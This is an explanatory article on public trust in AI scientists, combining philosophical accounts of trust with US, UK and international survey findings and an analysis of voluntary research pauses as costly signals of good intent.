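# Trust Between AI Scientists and the Public

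## What it means for the public to trust AI scientists

Public trust in AI scientists is the willingness of people outside the field to depend on the researchers who develop or study artificial intelligence, whether in companies, universities or independent institutes. People use products these researchers design, are affected by others they never chose, and learn how dangerous the technology is largely from the same researchers. Hardly anyone outside the field can check a claim such as "this model is safe to release", because doing so would take access to the model, computing power and years of training.

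Whether people trust AI scientists is a separate question from whether they should. Philosophers and psychologists developed most of the terms for discussing both questions while writing about friends, workplaces and nuclear power stations, and these terms apply to AI with some adjustment.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People who trust someone give that person an opportunity to harm them and feel confident that the person will not take it. Trust requires more than reliance. Baier imagines a shop where somebody has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy there, and they may rely on the new security guards to deter poisoners, but they no longer trust their fellow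 shoppers. How people feel when things go wrong shows whether they trusted someone or only relied on them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they would have felt disappointed but not betrayed.

Baier treats trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. In this case, A is a member of the public and B is an AI researcher. C might be a medical diagnosis, a job or, where the worry is existential risk (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), more or less everything. Trust can vary with C, since someone may trust researchers to find faults in a model but not to decide how schools should use it. The person trusted also gets some discretion, and can abuse it by doing too much. On Baier's account, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple out of kindness has acted in an untrustworthy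 way. By the same reasoning, trusting a researcher to report how dangerous a model is does not give that researcher the authority to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

"Accepted" suggests a choice, but most people never made one about AI. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explained that she never meant a voluntary act of acceptance, and that a person can trust without thinking about possible betrayals. The definition can therefore apply to members of the public who were never asked about AI. But under this definition, someone who lives with AI only because they cannot avoid it, and who expects the worst of its makers, is exposed to those makers without trusting them.

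The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person being trusted. For AI scientists, trustworthiness means the competence, honesty and goodwill that would justify depending on them. People may trust a swindler or fail to trust an honest expert. The entry also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, because even someone who reads all the evidence correctly can trust a dishonest person.

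### Why more trust is the wrong aim

If people can trust those who are not trustworthy, a rise in trust is not good news in itself. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) built her case on this point in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC. She argued that people don't need trust when they have proofs or guarantees, but that when they lack them, no system of checks can fully replace trust, since somebody has to trust the checkers. Some trust will therefore always go to the wrong people, and the sensible aim is to place it with good judgement, which may mean refusing it, for example to someone selling a pyramid scheme.

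In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill said that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be very useful to people who make a living by duping others. No one can obtain trust directly, because the other party gives or withholds it. An AI company can improve its conduct and give outsiders better evidence of it. A publicity campaign that raised trust and changed nothing else would not help the public and might harm it.

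O'Neill argues that people place trust well through active inquiry, which means tracing a claim to whoever made it, asking questions, and checking whether earlier claims held up. She thinks the main threat to trust is deception rather than secrecy. Hiding a conflict of interest is deception, but giving wrong directions in good faith is not, because the mistake is not deliberate. She is also sceptical of openness for its own sake, since large amounts of material that readers cannot check may leave them more confused. A long technical document on a model's safety could have this problem if no outsider had the means to repeat its tests.

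O'Neill also has doubts about polls. People who say they distrust scientists still rely on high-tech medical tests, and she thinks that when people have alternatives, their actions are better evidence of trust than their answers to pollsters. When they have no alternative, their actions show little about whether they trust. AI involves both situations. Anyone can decline to use a chatbot, but a job applicant may be unable to avoid an employer's screening software, and nobody can opt out of an accident involving a model that someone else runs. Survey answers are therefore the main evidence in the cases where people have the least choice, and O'Neill gives good reasons to read those answers cautiously.

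### Ability, benevolence and integrity

To judge whether someone deserves trust, one needs to know what to look for. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, went through earlier research, in which some lists of relevant traits ran to ten items, and reduced them to three:

- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
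- **Integrity** is adherence to principles which the person who trusts finds acceptable.

"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust much as Baier does, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It adds that people differ in their general propensity to trust, before they know anything about the other party.

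Suppose a researcher at an AI company tells a newspaper that her employer's new model is safe. She has a doctorate, and other scientists cite her work on training methods, but this is evidence of ability in only one domain. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who is excellent at technical analysis but whom nobody would send to meet an important customer. Likewise, knowing how to train a model is a different skill from foreseeing how fraudsters will use it. A record of correct safety judgements would be much better evidence of her ability to judge safety than her citations.

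Even if she has that record, a reader still does not know whether she would speak up if a test went badly. To find out, the reader would have to check whether she has published unwelcome results, corrected her own errors and kept her commitments. Even a spotless record of this kind may not be enough, because integrity in this model depends on what a person's principles are as well as on whether she follows them. A researcher might openly and consistently hold that faster progress justifies some risk to bystanders. She would not be dishonest, but bystanders who reject that principle would still have little reason to trust her.

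An AI scientist who tells the public that a model is safe may own shares in the company that built it. Psychologists at Yale in the 1950s, whose work Mayer and colleagues cite, assessed a speaker's trustworthiness by the motive to lie, and owning shares gives her one. Her shares don't prove that she is indifferent to the public, but they make her reassurance less informative, because an indifferent researcher in her position would have said the same thing. Proof of her good intentions would not settle whether the model is safe either, since a kind person who misreads a test result can do as much damage as a cynical one. Mayer and colleagues make the same point with the example of a well-meaning mentor who does not know how the firm works and wrecks a junior colleague's career.

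"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" describes trust between two parties inside an organisation, so applying it to millions of strangers takes some care. Benevolence is the hardest part to apply. The paper proposes that people learn about someone's benevolence slowly, by dealing with them, and that integrity counts for more early in a relationship because outsiders can judge it from observation and third-party reports. Most of the public will never deal with an AI scientist in person, so their relationship will probably never get past that early stage, which would make visible honesty unusually important.

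Baier held that trust includes a belief in the other person's goodwill as well as competence, a view she repeated in her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that people trust strangers without assuming their goodwill, and may instead presume something more like moral integrity. The philosopher Karen Jones once proposed widening "goodwill" to include conscientiousness, but later worried that the word would then cover any decent motive. When the public knows a scientist only from the news, goodwill can mean at most that she takes harm to strangers into account when she decides what to do.

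### The system, the scientist, the company and the regulator

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in at least four things: the system, the scientists who built it, the company that sells it and the regulator that allowed it onto the market. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) adopts a distinction from earlier work by Yang and colleagues between trust in the technology, which depends mainly on how useful and effective it is, and trust in the scientists or institutions behind it, which depends on what people think of their intentions and values. By Baier's standard, trust in a system is mostly reliance. A translation program that fails disappoints its user, as an alarm clock does when it doesn't ring, but the scientists, company and regulator can also betray people's trust.

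These attitudes can change separately. Suppose a hospital uses an AI program to read chest X-rays. For a year it does well on adult patients, and the doctors rely on it more and more. Then a university researcher publishes evidence that it misses fractures in children, and a journalist finds that the company that makes it had known for months. Trust in the company collapses. The researcher gains trust for telling people something they needed to know. The regulator loses some because it had approved the program on the company's own figures. The program is still as accurate on adults as before, and the doctors keep using it for them. If a survey then asked the hospital's patients whether they "trust AI", it would be hard to tell which of these changes their answers reflected.

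People count on the regulator mainly to police everyone else. Mayer and colleagues note that people will cooperate with someone they distrust if they expect an outside power to punish bad behaviour. A patient may accept the X-ray program for this reason alone. Wide use of a company's products is therefore weak evidence that the public trusts the company, and even weaker evidence that it trusts the company's scientists.

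### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In that example, trust builds slowly over a year of good service and then collapses quickly. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is normally easier to destroy than to create. He gave several reasons. Events that destroy trust, such as accidents or lies, are definite and visible, whereas much of what builds trust is uneventful, like another day on which a nuclear plant ran normally. People also give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more believable. Distrust then reinforces itself, because people avoid institutions they distrust and interpret what those institutions do next in light of their existing views.

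Part of this asymmetry is good reasoning. Suppose that every accident at an AI company eventually comes to light. An honest company always reports its accidents itself, and a dishonest one reports nine in ten and hides the rest. An observer who starts with even odds that the company is honest, and sees it report one accident, should raise the probability of honesty from 50 to about 53 per cent. Ten reported accidents in a row raise it to about 74 per cent, while a single proven cover-up lowers it to zero. The numbers are made up, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on their exact values. Dishonest companies also behave well most of the time, so good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty.

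Later research supports Slovic only in part. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reported two surveys that tested his claim on the nuclear power industry and the food supply. Whether the news was good or bad mattered, but so did people's prior trust in the industry. A 2013 review, *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception*, describes a stronger challenge from Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist, who distinguish confidence, which rests on performance against an objective standard, from social trust, which rests on shared values. A single failure to meet the standard can destroy confidence, while social trust is more resilient. On this view, Slovic mostly studied confidence, and his choice of nuclear power, an especially feared technology, may have made the asymmetry look more general than it is.

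There is also evidence that trust can rise when conduct improves. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that their trust in top management grew after the firm introduced an appraisal system they considered more acceptable. Employees' perceptions of management's ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link. However, the public has no direct experience of AI laboratories comparable to employees' experience of their own appraisal system.

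The asymmetry seems real but depends on circumstances. None of these studies dealt with AI scientists, so applying them here is partly guesswork, though the guess is fairly natural. Trust that rests on a clean safety record is fragile, and a single accident of a kind researchers had ruled out could undo years of it. People who believe the researchers share their priorities may be more forgiving.

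### The deficit model

Many scientists have believed that people distrust science because they don't know enough about it, and that explaining it to them will end their distrust. Scholars of science communication call this the deficit model. Some evidence about AI supports it. Palm and colleagues cite German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits in it, and an American comparison in which graduate students in computing or analytics were more positive about AI than the general public. But people who like a technology also tend to learn about it, so their enthusiasm may have led to their knowledge. These findings also concern attitudes to the technology, and a person can admire the technology while thinking poorly of the people in charge of it.

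The main objection to the deficit model is that distrust is often a judgement about motives and power, which technical facts do not address. Slovic saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that destroy trust, and rejected the idea that public ignorance or irrationality causes them. If a woman suspects that an AI company would hide a dangerous test result to protect its share price, a clear explanation of how neural networks learn will not help her, because it is evidence of the company's ability and she doubts its integrity. The deficit model also assumes that the scientists deserve the trust they lack, which is the point in dispute. Explanation is still useful, since people need information to place trust well, but she needs information about how the company behaves, in a form that she, or someone she has reason to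 believe, can check.

Besides explaining their work, AI scientists and the companies that employ many of them can voluntarily pause some of it, report accidents, let outsiders test their models and give citizens a part in decisions. They can also warn the public of danger and admit what they do not know and what they stand to gain.

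## What surveys show about trust in AI scientists

Pollsters seldom ask the public about AI scientists, though they often ask about artificial intelligence, the companies that sell it and how fast it is developing. The fullest evidence on AI scientists comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which has asked a panel of American adults the same questions about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general.

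### How FASS works

The researchers call these 13 questions Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation, or FASS. For ten of them, respondents rate on a five-point scale how strongly they agree with a statement such as "Scientists are trustworthy". For the other three, they say how often something happens, such as scientists taking responsibility when they make a mistake. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) gives the full wording.

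Statistical analysis sorts the 13 items into five factors, which are groups of questions that people tend to answer similarly. Credibility covers whether scientists are competent, are trustworthy and share the respondent's values. Prudence covers whether they feel superior to others, cut corners to get grants and publish, and do work that "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Unbiasedness covers whether they give the public unbiased conclusions and overcome human and political biases. Self-correction covers peer review, responsibility for mistakes and action against fraud. Benefit covers whether their findings have helped the country and people like the respondent. The researchers reverse the scores on the unflattering statements, so a higher score always means a more favorable view of scientists.

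Scores on the five factors predict whether people support more funding for science, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024). They also help explain why people who watch different news outlets hold different views on climate change. They are much weaker predictors of support for funding AI research. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that in 2025 the five factors and political ideology together accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research, compared with 46 per cent for science in general and, in 2023, 61 per cent for climate science. Of the five factors, benefit best predicted support for funding AI research.

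Support for federal funding is an imperfect test of trust, since someone who distrusts AI companies might want the government to pay for research so that the companies don't do all of it. FASS measures how trustworthy people think scientists are, not whether people would depend on them.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

Walter and colleagues used four waves of the Annenberg panel, which the survey firm SSRS recruited to represent US adults. The early 2023 wave recorded people's media habits. In November 2023, half of the panel rated climate scientists and the other half rated scientists in general. In February 2024, the half that had rated scientists in general rated "scientists working on artificial intelligence", and the other half rated scientists in general. The February 2025 wave, with 1,716 respondents, covered AI scientists and scientists in general again.

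Because of this split, the 2024 ratings of AI scientists come from 779 people, about half of the wave. Nobody rated two groups of scientists side by side, which probably reduced the temptation to exaggerate the contrast. The question also didn't specify where the scientists worked, so the average may combine answers from people who pictured a professor with answers from people who pictured an OpenAI employee.

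On the composite of all 13 items, AI scientists scored significantly lower than both climate scientists and scientists in general, in 2024 and again in 2025. The average scores, from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Factor and item | AI, 2024 | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility: competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Credibility: trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
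| Credibility: share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence: do not feel superior | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Prudence: no unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Prudence: do not cut corners | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiasedness: unbiased conclusions | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Unbiasedness: overcome biases | 2.72 | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Self-correction: peer review catches mistakes | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
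| Self-correction: take responsibility | 2.76 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Self-correction: act against fraud | 3.07 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Benefit: the country | 3.30 | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Benefit: people like me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the negative view of AI scientists mainly to the belief that their work causes unintended consequences. This item got the lowest score of the 13 in both years. In 2024 it also showed the widest gaps between AI scientists and both scientists in general (0.67 points) and climate scientists.

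The 2025 figures suggest that the public has doubts about AI scientists themselves as well as worries about side effects. The widest gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was on trustworthiness, at 0.59 points. The gap on unintended consequences had shrunk to 0.52, the same as on shared values, and the other two prudence items hardly differed between the groups. The simple average of the gaps within each factor was about 0.52 for benefit, 0.46 for credibility and only 0.23 for prudence.

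People rate AI scientists fairly close to other scientists on competence (a gap of 0.26) but well below them on trustworthiness and values. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, people have fewer doubts about AI scientists' ability than about their integrity and benevolence. Better testing might address the concern that AI research causes unintended consequences, which a person can hold without blaming anyone, but it probably wouldn't resolve doubts about the scientists' integrity and benevolence.

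The public doesn't regard AI research as especially sloppy. AI scientists scored almost as well as other scientists on peer review, fraud and cutting corners.

Many Americans also seem undecided about AI scientists, so low scores don't necessarily indicate distrust. In February 2024, 28 per cent of respondents agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, 27 per cent disagreed and 45 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. For scientists in general, 59 per cent agreed and 13 per cent disagreed. About half of respondents had no view on whether AI scientists share their values. This indecision is unsurprising, since few Americans could name an AI scientist. A large undecided group would produce an average near 3 on a five-point scale.

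AI scientists fared worse when the Annenberg researchers asked, in a question outside FASS, how much people trust various groups to act in the best interest of "people like you". Twelve per cent trusted AI scientists a lot or a great deal, compared with 36 per cent for scientists in general, 16 per cent for journalists and 5 per cent for business leaders. Another 54 per cent trusted AI scientists only a little or not at all. This question is closer to measuring goodwill than most of FASS is, and on it AI scientists rank nearer to business leaders than to scientists in general. Perhaps people assume that AI scientists work for businesses, but the survey did not ask about this.

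Between 2024 and 2025 the composite score for AI scientists did not change significantly. Walter and colleagues take this as evidence that the negativity is more than a passing reaction to something new, since more Americans were using AI by 2025. One item, the belief that AI research benefits "people like me", rose noticeably from 3.15 to 3.34, while perceived trustworthiness stayed the same. This is consistent with people finding a technology more useful without thinking any better of its makers, though it is risky to pick one item out of 13 after seeing the results.

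### Are views of AI scientists political?

Americans' views of AI scientists divide less by politics than their views of climate scientists or scientists in general. In 2023, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale. For scientists in general, the difference was 0.85 in both 2024 and 2025. For AI scientists, it was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in views of climate science, but 2 per cent for AI in 2025. Media habits also had much less to do with views of AI scientists than with views of the other groups.

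Low polarisation is mildly good news for AI scientists, because a person who distrusts them is probably not just following a party line. But it could also mean that neither party had yet told its supporters what to think. The study's lead author, Dror Walter, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

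His last survey wave was in February 2025, and the politics of AI have changed since. By the autumn of 2026, President Trump was opposing a slowdown in AI development, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that month that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship.

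Neither poll measured views of AI scientists, so neither overturns Walter's finding. But the partisan gap on speed suggests the finding could go out of date quickly, particularly if the public comes to see scientists as allies of one side in the argument over slowing down.

### Trust in scientists outside the United States

The largest international study of trust in scientists had favourable results. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They asked 12 questions about scientists' competence, benevolence, integrity and openness to other people's views. Trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low.

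Scientists scored 4.02 on competence, 3.58 on integrity, 3.55 on benevolence and 3.33 on openness. Worldwide, 78 per cent of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57 per cent thought most scientists were honest and 42 per cent thought they paid attention to what others think. So people seem to rate scientists in general higher on competence than on character, and Americans show a larger gap when they rate AI scientists.

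Cologna and colleagues also tested something close to the deficit model. People with a university education trusted scientists only very slightly more, and in most countries there was little or no credible evidence of a link. Trust was also not credibly higher in countries whose pupils scored better on science tests. Political orientation had no credible relationship with trust in most countries, so the American pattern is not universal.

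The survey has several limitations. It ran online, which left out much of the population in some countries. In places such as Ethiopia and India it ran in English, which favoured educated respondents. The researchers could not show that people in different countries used the answer scale in the same way, so small differences between national averages mean little.

The biggest limitation of the 68-country survey here is that respondents rated "scientists" without distinguishing between fields, so its figure is not evidence that the world trusts AI scientists. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises the assumption that all scientific occupations are alike, and the Annenberg results show that AI scientists can fall far below the average.

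It may also be somewhat out of date. Gale's *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* reports on the Wellcome Global Monitor, which surveyed more than 140,000 adults. In the countries it covered before, during and after the pandemic, 72 per cent had at least some trust in science in 2025, down from 80 per cent in 2020 and 77 per cent in 2018. Strong trust fell most among people who were struggling financially. Kikuchi's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026) likewise found that most people in the United States trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, but fewer than before the pandemic.

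British evidence suggests that trust in scientists depends heavily on who employs them. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 UK adults for King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. In the survey, 63 per cent rated their trust in scientists overall at seven or more out of ten, compared with 42 per cent for scientists working in government and 34 per cent for those in private companies. The researchers concluded that trust depended less on how expert people thought scientists were than on whether they felt scientists were on the side of people like them.

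The King's survey was not about AI, but many of the best-known AI scientists work for the companies that train the most capable models. If Britons' lower trust in company scientists extends to AI, these scientists start with less trust than a university physicist, regardless of their own conduct.

### Concern about AI is not distrust of scientists

Public concern about AI doesn't necessarily mean distrust of AI scientists, though newspapers often present any gloomy poll about AI as a sign of collapsing trust. Concern is an expectation about what might happen, while distrust is a judgement about a person or an organisation. Trusting scientists can even make people more concerned. Someone may fear that AI could cause human extinction because she believes the scientists who warn of it, while her neighbour may be unworried because he thinks they are exaggerating to attract investors. A poll would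 record her as more worried than her neighbour, even though she trusts the scientists more than he does.

The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of the 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes similar concerns in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. Corrupt government officials ranked first in that survey, while AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh.

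In a 2025 Pew report, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These figures compare the two groups' expectations, so they don't prove that the public disbelieves the experts. Most of the public may never have heard what the experts expect. AI experts also have careers that benefit from AI, so the two groups could agree on all the facts and still expect different things for themselves.

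People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily distrust AI scientists. In the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow". Some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the time, so a respondent who chose "too fast" may have been agreeing with them. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

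The CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the country needed it to compete and expected it to lead to medical and scientific discoveries. They wanted companies and government to manage it together, and tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly alone.

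People can also want the government to restrict AI without trusting it to do so well. In an earlier poll of 2,064 adults, conducted by CBS News (2026) in May, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on the issue.

The clearest illustration comes from a Quinnipiac University poll that put several of these questions to the same people. It followed an agreement on voluntary safety measures between President Trump and about twenty technology executives. The Egyptian news site El Balad, in El Balad's *استطلاع* (Arabic for "poll"), gives these results:

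- 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems might threaten human survival.
- 47 per cent wanted to slow the development of powerful AI so that its safety could be assessed, and 30 per cent wanted to pause it for the same reason.
- 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.
- 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China on AI.

The survey totals don't show whether people want a slowdown because they distrust the companies. If 77 per cent want to slow or pause AI and 74 per cent distrust company leaders, at least 51 per cent must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 151. That overlap isn't evidence of a link, since about 57 per cent would hold both views by chance if the two opinions were unrelated. Testing for a link would require comparing the answers of people who distrust company leaders with the answers of those who trust them.

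Wording probably matters too. Quinnipiac's options gave assessing safety as a reason for slowing down, whereas AP-NORC asked only about speed. This may partly explain why Quinnipiac's 77 per cent is higher than AP-NORC's 64 per cent, although asking whether something is too fast is also different from asking what to do about it.

### Distrust of companies

Survey questions about AI companies come closer to measuring trust in AI scientists, though they still concern a different group. The doubts they reveal are mostly about benevolence. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports an earlier Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, in which only 5 per cent thought that organisations representing their interests were leading the development of AI. The CBS poll in May found that large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace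 workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance medicine or make daily tasks easier.

YouGov found that 59 per cent of people in Britain had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52 per cent for arms manufacturers and 64 per cent for social media companies, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. The headline mentions trust, but an unfavourable opinion is not necessarily distrust. A person might dislike a company because its data centre is noisy and still believe what it reports about its safety tests.

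Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Bentley University and Gallup finding that only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. "Businesses" could include a bank or a supermarket that has never trained a model. YouGov's November 2026 question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI*, is more precise because it names the people respondents are asked to rate. But those people are chief executives, and some are not scientists.

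The Annenberg survey of February 2024 asked the same people the same question about AI scientists and business leaders. Sixty-three per cent had little or no trust in business leaders to act in their interest, compared with 54 per cent for AI scientists, so people did distinguish somewhat between the two groups. A safety researcher whose employer is unpopular might keep some trust of her own, but no published figures cover company safety researchers as a separate group.

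### What the surveys cannot show about causes

Most of these polls are cross-sectional, meaning they record the views of a sample of people at one time. They can show that two things are correlated, but not whether either causes the other.

In the British figures, 41 per cent of people who use AI daily had a favourable view of AI companies and 34 per cent an unfavourable one. Among people who never use it, 76 per cent had an unfavourable view. People who dislike AI companies have a reason not to use AI, and people whose jobs involve AI may use it daily and earn a living from it, so the figures don't show that getting people to try AI would improve their view of the companies. The Chapman survey also found less worry among heavy users, but David Brancaccio, who reported on it for Marketplace, said he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity was increasing trust or enthusiasts were simply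 optimists.

Trends over time give some reason to doubt that familiarity with AI increases trust in it. According to the Decoder article, the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent in about a year. Over the same period, the share who trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21 per cent, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Familiarity may still have increased trust while bad news reduced it, and repeated polls of different people can't rule that out.

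The Annenberg panel is better in this respect because it returns to the same pool of people. But Walter and colleagues compared group averages and did not report how individuals' views changed. A flat average could hide some people gaining trust while others lost it. They also say further research is needed to establish whether the link between media exposure and views of AI scientists is causal.

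The same problem arises when trying to explain the level of trust by what scientists or companies have done. The polls of September 2026 took place while company leaders were calling for a slowdown. Those calls may have frightened people, reassured them that someone was being honest, or reached too few of them to matter, and the totals are compatible with all three. A better test would randomly assign people to read different accounts of what a company did, such as one in which it reported an accident itself and one in which a journalist uncovered it, and then ask everyone the same questions about its scientists. Even this would measure only how people react to a story they have just read, not whether their trust would last until the next accident.

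## Why a voluntary pause might earn trust

A voluntary pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to research or a release that the people doing the work adopt without being legally required to. They usually do so to gain time to study a danger. Some scientists and campaigners also claim that the public will trust researchers more after seeing them stop.

In the Annenberg surveys, Americans doubted AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their competence, and a voluntary pause might address those doubts. RAND's *Examining public trust in science* reports that scientists often present expertise as the reason to trust them, while the public also judges their motives. Another impressive model would show that AI scientists are skilled, but not that they would give anything up to keep other people safe.

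### The Future of Life Institute's claim and Berg's explanation

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which followed soon after, argues that stepping back can "engineer trust between scientists and the societies they operate in" and then accelerate progress. It cites as a precedent the halt to some genetic experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules.

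FLI wrote one sentence about the idea that a pause might earn trust, and did not explain why it would. It mostly argued that the companies could use the six months to coordinate on safety.

The biochemist Paul Berg, one of the scientists behind the Asilomar moratorium, had offered an explanation two decades earlier in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004). He wrote that the public trusted the biologists because they raised the danger themselves, although they had every incentive to carry on undisturbed. If a journalist or a disaffected colleague had exposed the danger instead, he thought, people would have been suspicious of whatever followed. The biologists also accepted a considerable setback to their own research. They argued in front of reporters, who made up more than a tenth of the conference and were free to criticise it. They settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could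 form.

Berg was describing his own side's success from memory, and he cited no surveys. He also doubted that the model would work as well on later controversies such as embryonic stem cells, where economic interests and irreconcilable ethical views were obstacles. AI has plenty of both obstacles, but large economic interests also make a pause a greater sacrifice, and Berg's own account suggests that the sacrifice is part of what impresses people.

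### A pause as a costly signal

Economists and political scientists would call Berg's moratorium a costly signal, an act that shows good intent because those without that intent would seldom make the sacrifice it requires. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) starts from the problem that such signals solve, which is that people cannot credibly announce what only they know when others can see they have a reason to lie. Any AI company can say it puts safety first, so outsiders learn almost nothing when one does.

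Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives an example from biology. Some gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which a slow or sick animal could hardly do, so the jump is good evidence of fitness. Poisonous frogs have bright colours, but harmless frogs can evolve the same colours, which makes the warning less reliable. How much trust a pause should earn from the public likewise depends on how easily a careless developer could copy it.

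A little probability makes this exact. Call a developer careful if it would accept a real loss to avoid harming the public. Let *p* be the probability that an observer gives to a developer being careful before anything happens, *q* the chance that a careful developer pauses, and *r* the chance that a careless one does. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees a pause should now put the probability that the developer is careful at

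*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

In an invented example, 40 of 100 developers are careful (*p* = 0.4). If 60 per cent of the careful developers pause (*q* = 0.6) and 10 per cent of the careless ones do (*r* = 0.1), then 24 careful and 6 careless developers pause, so 80 per cent of those that pause are careful. If half of the careless developers pause instead (*r* = 0.5), 54 developers pause and only 44 per cent of them are careful, barely above the original 40 per cent. The table also shows the probability that a developer is careful if it had the same opportunity to pause but did not.

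| Chance that a careless developer pauses (*r*) | Probability of being careful after a pause | Probability of being careful after no pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the top row, the developers that carried on lose about as much credibility as they would for doing something mildly discreditable. Averaged over all 100 developers, the probability of being careful is still 40 per cent, so observers who reason this way get better at telling developers apart without becoming more trusting overall. This is closer to O'Neill's aim of placing trust well than to FLI's phrase about engineering it.

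A voluntary pause may show that a developer has good intentions, but it doesn't show competence, since an incompetent developer can pause too. If executives order the pause, the public learns more about them than about the scientists who work for them.

### What makes a pause easy to imitate

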